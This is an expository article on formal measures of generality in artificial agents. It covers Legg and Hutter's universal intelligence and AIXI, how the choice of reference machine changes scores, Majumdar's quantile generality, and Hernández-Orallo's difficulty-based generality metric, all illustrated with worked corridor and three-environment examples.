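# Formal measures of generality in artificial agents and their relation to exploration

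## Agents, environments and the meanings of "general"

Formal measures of generality are mathematical rules that score an artificial agent by how broad its competence is. Researchers want such measures because programs in artificial intelligence (AI) have long beaten the best humans at one thing while failing at nearly everything else. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol at Go in 2016. But as Leike pointed out in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), AlphaGo cannot play chess and Deep Blue cannot answer a question in English.

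Generality in an agent is hard to define, and researchers measure it in different ways. Some count the environments in which an agent does well. Others look at how fast it learns an unfamiliar task, or how accurately it predicts what the world will do. Exploration, or acting to learn about the environment, matters for all of these measures because an agent gathers much of its own evidence and is unlikely to learn about things it never tries.

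The word "agent" has no standard definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares OpenAI's description, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, with Anthropic's, which centers on a language model directing its own steps and tool use. The mathematical definition requires much less than either.

### The interaction loop

At each time step, the agent takes an action and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. The history is the sequence of all actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy is a rule that takes a history and returns the next action, or a probability for each possible action. An environment is a rule that takes a history and an action and returns probabilities for the next observation and reward.

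Leike mostly treats "agent" and "policy" as the same thing. Two programs count as one agent if they would act the same way after every possible history, even if their internal workings are entirely different. Any measure that depends only on the policy must therefore give them the same score.

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) use reward to represent a goal because this requires no shared language. A trainer can use treats to teach a dog many different tricks, while the dog's own aim, to get more treats, stays the same.

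The value of a policy in an environment is the total reward it can expect there, usually with later rewards counting for less. One common form is

V = (1 − γ) · E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, E is the average over everything that chance might do, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, so does V. With γ = 0.95 the agent looks about 20 steps ahead, since rewards much further off shrink to almost nothing.

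All of this assumes that the agent is clearly separate from its environment. Leike calls this the dualistic model and acknowledges that it suits board games and video games better than it suits a real machine, which is part of the world it acts on.

### A corridor with five cells

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) illustrates these terms with a corridor of five cells, numbered −2 to 2. The agent starts in cell 0 and has two actions, L and R, which move it one cell left or right. Either action can fail, and then the agent stays where it is. A successful L in cell −2, or R in cell 2, sends the agent back to cell 0.

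Cifuentes does not specify the success rates and uses no rewards. Here, L succeeds with probability 0.9 and R with probability 0.6, and the agent receives a reward of 0.2 each time it arrives in cell −2, 1 each time it arrives in cell 2, and 0 otherwise.

An agent that always presses L loops from the middle to −1, to −2 and back to the middle. Each lap needs three successful presses, which take 3/0.9, or about 3.3, steps on average, and gives a reward of 0.2 once, or 0.06 per step. An agent that always presses R makes the same kind of loop on the other side, more slowly but for a larger reward, and averages 0.20 per step. The best policy from the middle goes right to cell 2 and then shuttles between cells 1 and 2. Each round trip takes 1/0.9 + 1/0.6, or about 2.8, steps, and the average reward is 0.36 per step. At γ = 0.95, the discounted values from the middle are 0.06, 0.20 and 0.34, close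 to these averages.

The corridor is a Markov decision process, meaning that what happens next depends only on the current cell and the action. An agent that can see its cell number therefore needs no memory to act well. If the number is hidden, the agent needs memory to infer its position from its past presses and rewards. This is why the general definition of a policy starts from the whole history.

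### Exploration, and predictions about untried actions

An agent that begins in the corridor with no knowledge might press L twice, arrive in cell −2 and collect 0.2. It can then exploit, by pressing L for a reward it has already found, or explore, by trying R and perhaps losing reward in the meantime. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) describes this choice as a crucial open problem of the field.

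An agent that steps into cell 1 once and turns back learns only that R works at least sometimes, because cell 1 gives no reward. To find the large reward, it must press R successfully twice, starting from the middle. This takes about 3.3 steps on average, enough time to complete one lap on the left and collect a reward of 0.2. After that, the gain is 0.30 per step for as long as the agent continues.

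Whether exploration is worthwhile depends on how far into the future rewards count. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 every cycle with one that explores for 80 cycles, averaging only 0.2, and then earns 1.0 per cycle. After 100 cycles the early earner has about 90 and the explorer 36. The explorer catches up only at cycle 640. With discounting, the early earner scores higher at γ = 0.95 (0.90 to 0.21), but the explorer scores higher at γ = 0.999 (0.94 to 0.90). Neither discount factor is the correct one, so the two agents have no fixed ranking.

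Exploring can also cause permanent losses. Leike warns of traps, states from which an agent can never recover the value it could have had. The corridor has none, because the agent can get from any cell to any other. If a pit beyond cell 2 replaced the jump back to the middle, an agent that pressed R in cell 2 out of curiosity would end the run.

A second distinction is between on-policy prediction, which is about what follows the actions the agent takes, and off-policy prediction, which is about what would follow actions it does not take. After a thousand presses, the agent that always presses L will typically estimate L's success rate to within about 0.01 of the true 0.9. If it began by giving equal weight to every possible success rate for R, and it treats the two actions as unrelated, its estimate for R starts at 0.5 and is still 0.5 after a million presses of L. It has also never seen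 cells 1 and 2.

The positive part of this result holds far beyond the corridor example. A Bayesian agent assigns weights to the possible environments and updates them as evidence comes in. If it initially gives the true environment some weight, its on-policy predictions approach the truth with probability 1. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) derives this standard result from an older theorem about predicting sequences. There is no such guarantee for predictions about actions the agent avoids.

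Off-policy prediction is still possible when the data cover the relevant actions. Ghiassian, Patterson and White (2018), in *Online Off-policy Prediction*, study how to make predictions about one behaviour from data generated by another. An agent that wanders the corridor at random could learn the value of the shuttle policy without ever adopting it, because its random actions include every press that the shuttle policy would make. Leike connects this to exploration because an agent that explores enough takes every action some of the time, so on-policy learning covers them all.

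### Generality, capability, generalisation and intelligence

Writers use these four words loosely, and sometimes interchangeably. Generality, as above, is how widely an agent's competence extends. Capability is how hard the tasks are that it can solve. Deep Blue had a great deal of capability but hardly any generality. Legg and Hutter point out that if the rules of chess were changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until engineers had reworked it. By contrast, an office assistant that could handle every kind of simple request its users make, such as setting reminders, adding up columns, finding files and translating short phrases, but failed at anything hard, would be general but not very capable.

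Generalisation is success on cases that differ from those the agent learned from. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, gives the example of a program that plays tic-tac-toe by running through every possible continuation. It plays perfectly and generalises to nothing, because no position can be new to it. Join a thousand such programs behind one switch and the result would be competent at a thousand games, so it would have some generality, still without generalisation. An image classifier that sorts new photographs of cats and dogs has the reverse profile, since it generalises within a single narrow task. Chollet also asks to whom a case is new. A situation can be new to the program while its developer foresaw it and wrote the answer in, and he wants a stricter standard that counts the developer's knowledge too. (He uses the word "generality" for a very high grade of generalisation,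 one that spans the range of human tasks. Readers who move between his paper and others should keep that in mind.)

In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains agents by reward, one simple measure of generalisation is the generalisation gap. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines it as the expected return in the training settings minus the expected return in the test settings. Suppose an agent has learned the shuttle policy by rote, and the two rewards are then swapped, so that cell −2 gives 1 and cell 2 gives 0.2. Its average reward falls from 0.36 per step to about 0.07, a gap of 0.29. But a small gap does not show that an agent is competent. An agent that only moves between the middle and cell 1 gets no reward in either corridor, so its gap is zero.

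Of these terms, "intelligence" has the least settled meaning. Legg and Hutter define it as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", which makes generality part of the definition. Chollet defines it as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. On his account, playing chess well is evidence of intelligence in a person, who wasn't born with the skill and had to acquire it by general means, but not in a chess program. Conversely, a fast learner that has not yet learned anything is intelligent in Chollet's sense but has almost no capability.

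A more intelligent agent can also do worse than a less intelligent one in a particular case. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who points to one ten-dollar note after another and asks "Yes or no?". For twelve rounds, answering "yes" wins the note. In the thirteenth, a sensible player says "yes" without hesitation and the questioner shoots him. A less intelligent player might have survived by missing the pattern and saying "no".

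In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) prefer to leave intelligence out of evaluation altogether. They object to treating it as a hidden trait that explains performance. They compared language models on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles often taken as a test of intelligence, and on LMArena, which ranks models by human preference. The models that did better on the puzzles were not reliably the ones people preferred, which is a reason not to use one score as a proxy for the other. This does not show that no common trait exists, since the puzzles may be a poor test of it.

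### Three choices behind every measure

Measuring how widely competent an agent is requires choosing a set of cases, what to score in each case, and how to weight the cases. The cases might be environments, goals within one environment, or levels of difficulty. The score might measure success, speed of learning, or the accuracy of predictions. The weights might be equal, favour simple cases, or reflect how often each case occurs in practice.

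In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) defines general intelligence relative to a family of tasks, a probability distribution over them, a way of scoring performance, and a budget of resources such as computing power and practice. Without these, he regards the claim that a system is generally intelligent as undefined rather than false. Similarly, *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* (Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette, 2022) calls one model more general than another only relative to a stated set of tasks and a performance threshold.

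This relativity appears in the corridor even without Majumdar's axioms, so it is not just a result of what he assumed. The last column of the table replaces rewards with a goal from Cifuentes, which is to reach either end and be in the middle on the very next step.

| Policy | Reward per step | Reward per step with the two rewards exchanged | Chance of achieving the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.9 |
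| Always right | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.6 |
| Shuttle between 1 and 2 | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0 |

The shuttle earns the most reward in the original corridor but never achieves the goal, because at cell 2 it turns back towards cell 1. The weights matter just as much. If the two reward columns are weighted equally, the shuttle averages 0.22 and the always-left policy 0.18. If the original corridor's weight is below about 0.43, the always-left policy scores higher, although neither agent has changed.

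Existing measures of generality fall into four families. The first averages an agent's success across environments. The best-known example, Legg and Hutter's, uses the agent's expected reward in every environment that a computer could simulate and gives simpler environments more weight. The second family sorts tasks by difficulty, or by the human ability they draw on, and scores how completely an agent covers them up to some level. The third, which includes Chollet's measure, scores the skill an agent learns relative to the experience and built-in knowledge it needed. The fourth scores the agent's world model, which is its estimate of what the environment will do after each possible action. It does this either directly or, as in *Learning in embodied action-perception loops through exploration* (2011), by how well plans based on the model work in navigation and reward tasks.

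## Average success over all computable environments

In the corridor example, whether the always-left policy or the shuttle ranked higher depended on how much weight each set of rewards received, and the example gave no rule for choosing the weights. Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* weights each environment that a computer could simulate according to the length of the shortest program that describes it.

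### The formula and its parts

The universal intelligence of a policy π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all the environments μ in the class, V(π, μ) is the value of π in μ, and K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ.

An environment belongs to the class only if it is computable, meaning that some program can calculate the probability of every observation and reward. Events in it can still be random. For example, a very short program can give heads and tails a probability of one half each, even though no program prints the results of a particular endless run of coin flips. Legg and Hutter leave out the other environments because many have no finite description, so nobody could test an agent in them with a computer.

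V in this formula is the expected total reward, without the discounting used for the corridor. A fixed discount factor makes an agent look only a fixed distance ahead, and whatever that distance is, some task requires looking further. Looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe, for example, but not for chess. Legg and Hutter therefore drop the discount factor and admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, which keeps V between 0 and 1. The corridor would qualify if its rewards halved at every step.

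Kolmogorov complexity is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object on a chosen computer, the reference machine. This machine must be universal, meaning it can imitate any other computer. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it, while a long irregular string has high complexity because no program much shorter than the string can print it. Legg and Hutter apply this to environments by numbering them in a list and taking the complexity of each environment's number.

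The weights cannot all be equal, because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give complex environments less weight, appealing to Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits all four numbers and gives 58 next, but 58 counts as wrong on intelligence tests. If preferring simple hypotheses is part of intelligence, a measure of intelligence should reward that preference on average, and giving simple environments more weight does this. Each extra bit of program halves the weight because a bit has two possible values. The weights add up to at most 1, so Υ also lies between 0 and 1.

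A complex environment need not be difficult. Legg and Hutter imagine one that only a long program can describe, because its actions and observations are related in many ways, but that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. They weight environments by complexity because Occam's razor applies to hypotheses about the world, not to the effort of earning a reward, though other measures do use difficulty.

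Legg and Hutter check the formula against a few simple agents. A random agent does badly in almost every environment. A better agent keeps a table of which action has brought the best reward after each observation, and tries a random action one time in ten. It finds some structure in most environments but does poorly in one modeled on a playground slide. In that environment, resting at the bottom at step k gives a reward of 2^(−k−4), climbing gives none, and sliding down at step k gives 2^(−k). An agent that always rests receives 1/16 in total, while one that alternates between climbing and sliding receives 1/3. The table-based agent mostly rests because it compares only immediate rewards. An agent that adds up the next two rewards climbs, so Legg and Hutter expect it to score higher. Deep Blue scores below the table-based agent because it receives reward only in chess, which has a small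 weight in the formula.

### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

Legg and Hutter derived the measure from AIXI, a theoretical Bayesian agent that Hutter had devised earlier. AIXI begins by giving every computable environment μ the weight 2^(−K(μ)). After each observation, it updates the weights, considers every possible course of future actions and responses, averages over the environments that remain, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

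Suppose only three environments exist, with complexities of 2, 3 and 5 bits. Their weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32, a ratio of 8 to 4 to 1, so AIXI initially assigns them probabilities of about 62%, 31% and 8%. If its first observation is impossible in the two-bit environment and equally likely in the other two, the probability of the three-bit environment rises to 80% and that of the five-bit environment to 20%.

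Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, give a short explanation of why AIXI has the highest Υ. The universal mixture combines all the environments into one, in which each is drawn according to its weight. A policy's Υ is its value in this mixture. AIXI is defined as the policy with the highest value there, so no policy can have a higher Υ. AIXI still fails in some environments because it explores too little.

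Nobody can run AIXI, because no program computes K. But computable policies can get arbitrarily close to its score, at least in the version of the measure that Leike and Hutter use, which discounts later rewards. One such policy uses a table of AIXI's actions for every possible history of the first k steps, then acts arbitrarily. If k is large, the rewards after step k hardly matter. The resulting agent resembles Chollet's exhaustive tic-tac-toe player on a vastly larger scale. It has a nearly maximal score but stops adapting at step k.

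AIXI is still a reference point. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Legg and Hutter, places "Universal AI" at the end of the continuum of machine intelligence.

### A specialist that outscores an all-rounder

Two agents, a specialist and an all-rounder, act in the same three environments. The specialist has a value of 1 in the two-bit environment and 0 in the other two. The all-rounder has a value of 0.6 in all three.

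Specialist: 1/4 × 1 = 0.250

All-rounder: (1/4 + 1/8 + 1/32) × 0.6 ≈ 0.244

The specialist gets the higher score, although it fails completely in two of the three environments. The all-rounder would need a value of about 0.62 in every environment to overtake it. An agent with perfect scores in the three-bit and five-bit environments and 0 in the two-bit one would get only 0.156, which is less than the specialist gets from mastering the two-bit environment alone.

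Deep Blue's low score now looks less reassuring, because it results from the complexity of chess. A specialist in something simple would score much higher. A specialist in the five-bit environment scores 0.031, and an equally competent specialist in the two-bit environment scores eight times as much. Υ is the expected success in an environment drawn at random with these weights. Breadth usually raises it, but a high value in one heavily weighted environment can make up for a lack of breadth.

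The example includes only three isolated environments. In the full class, a simple environment has many close variants with slightly longer programs, and a specialist that earned nothing in any of them would be unusual. The full sum may therefore favour breadth more often than the example suggests, although it has no term for breadth itself.

Legg and Hutter could reply that simple environments should dominate because Occam's razor recommends it. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects Occam's razor as the motivation for the formula. Preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence is a rule for making predictions. One can follow it and still deny that success in a simple environment should count eight times as much as success in an environment three bits more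 complex.

### How the reference machine changes the scores

The best-known objection to the measure grants the appeal to simplicity and asks whose simplicity it is. It has four premises:

1. An agent's score depends on the weights 2^(−K(μ)).
2. K(μ) is a program length on one reference machine, and other universal machines can give other lengths.
3. The definition does not single out one machine.
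4. Changing the machine can reverse the order of two agents and can move a score from near the top to near the bottom.

It concludes that a score describes an agent and a machine together, and not the agent alone.

Legg and Hutter accept the first three premises and part of the fourth, since they acknowledge that agents' relative intelligence can change with the machine. The invariance theorem protects the measure to a degree. If an interpreter of c bits lets one machine imitate another, switching to the imitating machine adds at most c bits to the complexity of anything. This hardly matters for a string of a million bits. In the formula for Υ, however, c extra bits divide a weight by 2^c, so ten bits divide it by 1,024. Even a one-bit change matters in the three-environment example. If a new machine swaps the complexities of the two simplest environments, which are 2 and 3 bits, the specialist's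 score falls to 0.125 while the all-rounder's stays at 0.244.

Leike and Hutter prove the strong form of premise 4. Their main tool is a lemma showing that mixing any computable environment into any universal mixture, in any rational proportion less than 1, produces another universal mixture. A universal mixture can therefore put 99.9% of its weight on any chosen computable environment.

Changing the weights on environments can reduce AIXI's score to almost 0. One possible environment gives a reward of 0 forever after AIXI's first action and a reward of 1 forever after any other first action. If this environment gets 99.9% of the weight in the score while AIXI keeps using its old weights, AIXI and every other policy that always starts with the same action score at most 0.001. Policies that always start with a different action score at least 0.999.

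Leike and Hutter raise the score of a chosen computable policy, such as "do nothing", by using what they call a dogmatic prior. This prior puts most of its weight on an environment that behaves like the ordinary mixture while the agent follows the policy, but gives a reward of 0 forever after the first deviation. An agent that follows the policy never receives evidence against this environment, because it looks identical to the ordinary mixture until the agent deviates. The weights can be set so that the expected value of deviating is below a threshold such as 0.01. AIXI then follows the policy whenever it expects more than that threshold from doing so. With a small enough threshold, the score of "do nothing" can be brought as close as desired to the maximum. An AIXI built on such a prior can also score close to the minimum when a different machine is used for scoring.

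The choice of universal Turing machine matters much less in pure prediction, where changing the machine adds only a constant number of errors, because the predictor's guesses don't affect the data it receives. An agent's actions do affect its data, so a bad prior can keep it from getting the experience that would correct that prior.

A measure over all computable environments needs a choice of weights to rank agents. Without weights, one could call an agent better than another only if it does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in at least one. Leike and Hutter show that no agent is better than any other in this sense, because for any two policies that could be compared this way, some computable environment rewards the supposedly worse one and punishes the other.

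### Natural machines

The machines in these proofs are contrived, and nobody would choose them in good faith. Legg and Hutter suggest limiting the complexity of the reference machine itself. They expect the choice between simple machines to make little difference for highly intelligent agents, and they report that it did not much affect the ordering of their simple agents. Their expectation is unproven, but Leike and Hutter do not refute it. They show that bad machines exist, which leaves open whether two ordinary machines would lead to very different evaluations of ordinary agents.

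There is still no satisfactory definition of a "natural" universal machine. Leike and Hutter discuss an attempt by Markus Müller, who imagined universal machines simulating one another at random, with shorter interpreters more likely, and looked for the machines the process would settle on, but it does not settle. They also consider requiring a short interpreter in both directions between the chosen machine and some standard one. This still leaves the standard machine to be chosen, and by their own figures the requirement is weak. For a dogmatic prior with a threshold of 0.01, the interpreter that runs the ordinary machine on the dogmatic one needs at most 7 bits. The bound in the other direction grows with the complexity of the favoured policy, so it is small for a very simple policy such as "do nothing". A tighter limit would help, but even a change of one bit per environment reversed the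 three-environment ranking.

*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) adds the condition that a class of universal machines with desirable properties for induction, if one exists, cannot allow arbitrary weights on machines or mixtures. This excludes the blending trick but does not identify the class.

The latest candidate for a natural machine is a language model. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) treats a prompt as a program and the model as the computer that runs it. A prompt takes more bits to encode the less probable its words are under the model. "The kings and queens of England" takes few bits and produces a long list, which a bare Turing machine could print only from a program that contained the names. Hernández-Orallo graded the difficulty of sequence puzzles by these bit counts plus a term for running time, then tested twelve language models on them. With a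 reference model of 14 billion parameters, the models tended to succeed less often on puzzles graded as harder (a rank correlation of −0.79).

So these complexities track something that makes puzzles hard for language models. But the twelve models presumably learned from much the same human writing as the reference model, so their agreement with it is not evidence that the choice of reference model is neutral. Hernández-Orallo does not claim neutrality, and describes the choice as fixing the representations to human culture. Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that was in no way centred on humans, so this reply gives up part of their goal. The puzzles also don't involve environments that respond to actions, where the choice of machine causes the most serious problems.

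*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that universal machines are not unique and fixes one as its reference. This is reasonable in a proof, where everything uses the same machine, but it gives no reason to trust one machine's ranking of agents over another's. *Realism about the external world* (2026) counts a result as a prediction of its theory only if it holds for every universal machine. By that standard, Υ cannot rank any two deterministic policies whose actions differ at some point while rewards still matter, because Leike and Hutter's constructions provide one machine under which the first policy scores higher and another under which the second does.

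### Smaller classes of environments

Another reply is to stop averaging over all computable environments. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) replaces the infinite sum with a finite list of tasks, each with a weight and a performance score between 0 and 1. *Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds* (2026) objects that Legg and Hutter offer no concrete, computable family of tasks, and builds one from combinations of rules. Both approaches produce a computable score. However, the weights are still a choice, although the evaluator now sets them instead of the machine, and the specialist can still win, since the three-environment example is itself a finite list.

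Restricting the class of environments does not reliably protect a Bayesian agent from a bad prior either. Leike and Hutter point out that a dogmatic prior can trap AIXI in any rewarding loop of a Markov decision process, or on any slot machine that sometimes pays. In a game of predicting bits, it can make AIXI copy a policy that is right only a third of the time, which is worse than guessing. They name two exceptions. An agent that maximizes only the next reward succeeds at predicting bits, because the prospect of later punishment does not affect its choices. And in Markov decision processes where the agent can always return to every state, as in the corridor, the best Bayesian policy approaches the optimal value as the agent looks further ahead. This second exception protects the agent's eventual performance from its own prior, but an evaluator still has to decide how to weight one corridor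 against another.

Bennett (2022), in *Computable Artificial General Intelligence*, traces the problem to the interpreter between AIXI's program and the world. He removes the interpreter by describing agent and world together with one finite set of simple programs. He then prefers the rules that would work for the most tasks, a property he calls weakness. Weakness is computable, and counting tasks comes closer to measuring breadth than averaging reward does. The count depends on which set of programs describes the tasks, so an evaluator can change the result by choosing a set that splits one kind of task into many, although Bennett claims that weakness is objective. He can answer that physical reality determines the set, but an evaluator would still have to know which programs it contains.

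### Generality relative to a stated distribution

Perhaps the dependence is not a fault. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) argues, about its own measure, that intelligence is always intelligence with respect to some domain, and that a measure should reflect this. Majumdar, whose definition requires a stated distribution over tasks and a resource budget B, turns the same idea into a formula. Let Π(τ, A; B) be agent A's performance on task τ within the budget, on a scale from 0 to 1. Generality is then expected performance:

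G(A) = E[Π(τ, A; B)], with τ drawn from the stated distribution.

Universal intelligence has nearly the same form, but it derives its weights from program lengths and has no budget. Majumdar also defines a quantile version, G_δ(A), the highest level θ that the agent reaches or exceeds with probability at least 1 − δ. If δ is 0.1, the agent can do arbitrarily badly on tasks that make up a tenth of the probability without lowering its score.

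His breadth requirement has the same structure, since the agent must reach a set level on all but a share δ of tasks. Majumdar proves that this property is fragile. He takes any task on which the agent falls short and mixes a share η of it into the distribution. This changes the probability of any group of tasks by at most η, but the agent now fails with probability at least η. He describes such shifts as arbitrarily small, but the proof works only when η is larger than δ. With a tolerance of 10%, the shift has to move more than 10% of the probability. An agent that fails on 2% of tasks withstands every shift of up to 8 percentage points, because no such shift can push its failures above 10%. An arbitrarily small shift is enough only if the agent already fails on 10% of tasks.

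His theorem about altered tasks, such as paraphrased questions, has a similar gap. It concludes that an agent is not robust if some alteration hurts the agent's performance on any nonzero share of tasks. The last step of the proof holds only if the robustness requirement tolerates no failures. If the requirement tolerates failures on 5% of tasks, an agent can still meet it when an alteration hurts performance on 1%.

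Majumdar's other main result is that no program can always correctly determine from an agent's code whether the agent is general, so no agent can certify its own generality in this way. He uses Rice's theorem, which rules out a perfect test for any non-trivial property of what arbitrary programs compute. The argument is sound for agents without limits, because a program may sit idle for a very long time before it does anything, and no method can always tell whether it ever will.

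But Majumdar's agents must stay within a budget. If the budget caps running time and the list of tasks is finite, an examiner can run the agent on every task and calculate its score. If there are infinitely many tasks with computable probabilities, the examiner can work through them until the rest have a combined probability below 0.001, which gives the average to within 0.001. It may still be impossible to decide whether an agent passes when its average is exactly at the threshold, but this is a much smaller obstacle than the theorem suggests.

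### Does the quantile version repair the fault?

Dividing the three environments' weights by their sum gives probabilities of 0.615, 0.308 and 0.077. The table adds a third agent, with a value of 0.7 in the two simpler environments and 0 in the five-bit one.

| Agent (values in the 2-, 3- and 5-bit environments) | Υ | Expected performance | Quantile, δ = 0.05 | Quantile, δ = 0.1 | Quantile, δ = 0.4 |
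|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist (1, 0, 0) | 0.250 | 0.615 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All-rounder (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) | 0.244 | 0.600 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Two-environment agent (0.7, 0.7, 0) | 0.263 | 0.646 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Expected performance ranks the agents in the same order as Υ, so stating the distribution openly does not help the all-rounder. The quantile does help it if δ is small. At δ = 0.1 the specialist's score drops to 0, because it fails with probability 0.385. But the two-environment agent now beats the all-rounder, since its only failure has a probability of 0.077, which is below δ. The all-rounder ranks first only when δ is below 0.077. At δ = 0.4 the specialist ranks first again, with a perfect score.

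The quantile therefore only partly solves the problem. An agent can still neglect any set of environments whose combined probability is at most δ, and which sets qualify depends on the weights. If the weights come from program lengths, the objection about the reference machine also applies to the quantile.

The quantile can also jump when the average changes only slightly. At δ = 0.4, shifting two percentage points of probability away from the two-bit environment drops the specialist's quantile from 1 to 0, while its expected performance falls by only 0.02. And at a low δ, the quantile doesn't reflect differences above the guaranteed level. An agent with values of 1, 1 and 0.6 ties with the all-rounder at δ = 0.05, although it does better in two environments and worse in none.

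Setting δ to zero would close the loophole in the example, because the score would then be the agent's worst result. Majumdar rejects worst-case scoring because adding a single adversarial task can give every agent the same score. But with infinitely many environments, any δ above zero leaves a very large loophole, because some finite set of environments carries at least 1 − δ of the probability. An agent that did perfectly in that set would get a perfect quantile score even if it failed in all of the infinitely many others.

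## Breadth up to a level of difficulty and across human abilities

No agent with limited resources can succeed at everything, so a usable measure of generality must allow some failures. Majumdar's quantile allows failure on a fixed share of tasks, regardless of which ones. In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) allow failure on tasks that are too hard. They count an agent as fully general if it solves every task up to some level of difficulty, however low.

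A motivating example compares two agents on six tasks, each made up of four pass-or-fail items. Both agents average 0.625, but the first scores about the same on every task, while the second fails two tasks completely. The first looks more general until the items are sorted by difficulty. The second is then seen to be reliable on easy items and to fail mostly on hard ones, while the first is equally inconsistent at every level of difficulty because it always fails one of the four kinds of problem in the set. The first agent's scores look even only because of how the evaluator grouped the items.

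### Capability, spread and generality as formulas

The calculation needs a number h for the difficulty of each task. Evaluators can derive h from a property of the task itself, such as the size of a maze, or from how many other agents fail the task. Let ψ(h) be the agent's average success, between 0 and 1, on all tasks of difficulty h. A plot of ψ(h) against h is the agent characteristic curve.

Capability is the area under this curve:

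Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

An agent that solves everything up to difficulty 5 and nothing beyond has a capability of 5, so capability has the same units as difficulty.

The curve's first moment counts each success in proportion to its difficulty:

M = ∫ h · ψ(h) dh

M divided by Ψ is the average difficulty of the tasks the agent solves. For an agent that solves everything up to Ψ and nothing beyond, that average is half of Ψ, which makes 2M equal to Ψ². Any other curve with the same area trades successes on easier tasks for successes on harder ones, so 2M is larger than Ψ². The spread is the square root of the difference, and generality is 1 divided by the spread:

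S = √(2M − Ψ²)

Γ = 1/S

If the curve never rises, one can picture the agent as having a difficulty ceiling that varies from task to task, where ψ(h) is the chance that the ceiling is above h. Capability is the average ceiling, and spread is its standard deviation. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues prove this for ceilings that follow a bell curve, and the same algebra works for any ψ that never rises.

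The table compares three agents on difficulties from 0 to 10. All have a capability of 5, and they would have the same average score if every difficulty were equally common.

| Agent | Capability Ψ | First moment M | Spread S | Generality Γ | Normalised generality γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves everything up to 5, nothing above | 5 | 12.5 | 0 | infinite | +1 |
| Succeeds half the time at every difficulty | 5 | 25 | 5 | 0.2 | 0 |
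| Solves everything above 5, nothing below | 5 | 37.5 | 7.07 | 0.14 | −1 |

The last column allows comparisons between tests with different difficulty scales. On a scale from 0 to q, an agent with a flat curve has S² = Ψ(q − Ψ), and the largest possible S² is twice that. Normalised generality compares the agent with the flat curve:

γ = 1 − S² / (Ψ(q − Ψ))

This version leaves out the square root in the paper's printed formula. That formula takes the root of a quantity that is negative for every agent with γ above 0, so it cannot produce the stated range of −1 to +1. Taking the root of the absolute value and then restoring the sign would also give that range, but with different values in between. An agent that solves 75% of the tasks below difficulty 5 and 25% of those above it scores 0.5 without the root and 0.71 with it. It is therefore safer to compare the paper's published averages with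 each other than to read them as absolute amounts.

An agent's capability can grow without reducing its generality. If its whole curve moves k units to the right and it solves all the easier tasks this adds, its capability rises by k and its spread stays the same. Full generality also makes agents predictable. A fully general agent that solves a task also solves every easier one, and the more capable of two such agents solves everything the other does.

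*I.G.* (Hernández-Orallo, 2018) describes an earlier version of the measure and offers an argument for why generality should exist. If three situations are equally likely, a species that can handle the two easy ones does better than a species that can handle only the hard one. Using limited resources on the easiest tasks first produces the same curve as a fully general agent. But this argument depends on the assumption that each task requires its own resources. When one skill serves many tasks, a hard task in a familiar field may require fewer additional resources than an easy one in a new field, and specialising can be more efficient.

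### Mazes, letters, odours and flowers

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the measure to people, animals and programs in five experiments. They based the difficulty of each task on the task itself rather than on how well the subjects did.

| Test | Subjects | What makes a task harder | Mean γ | Correlation between γ and capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 496 people | Features of the maze, such as its size | 0.31 | 0.03 |
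| Letter series | 48 people, 12 programs | A longer or slower program for generating the series | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Object recognition | People, macaques, 6 neural networks | More distortion of the image | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Odour memory | 10 rats | More odours to remember | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Iris flowers, by neighbours | 419 classifiers | More of the ten most similar flowers belong to other species | 0.75 | −0.32 |
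| Iris flowers, by tree depth | The same classifiers | More conditions needed to identify the flower | 0.84 | 0.11 |

Each person in the maze experiment attempted 23 mazes, looking for a route that collected as many yellow dots as possible. Average generality was low, but participants differed widely. Some were very general, while about 13% had a negative γ, meaning that they tended to fail the easier mazes. These participants may have used strategies that suit only some mazes, such as staying in the middle. Maze difficulty ranged from 8.88 to 19.41, so no maze was trivial, and the test could not show whether everyone succeeds at trivial mazes.

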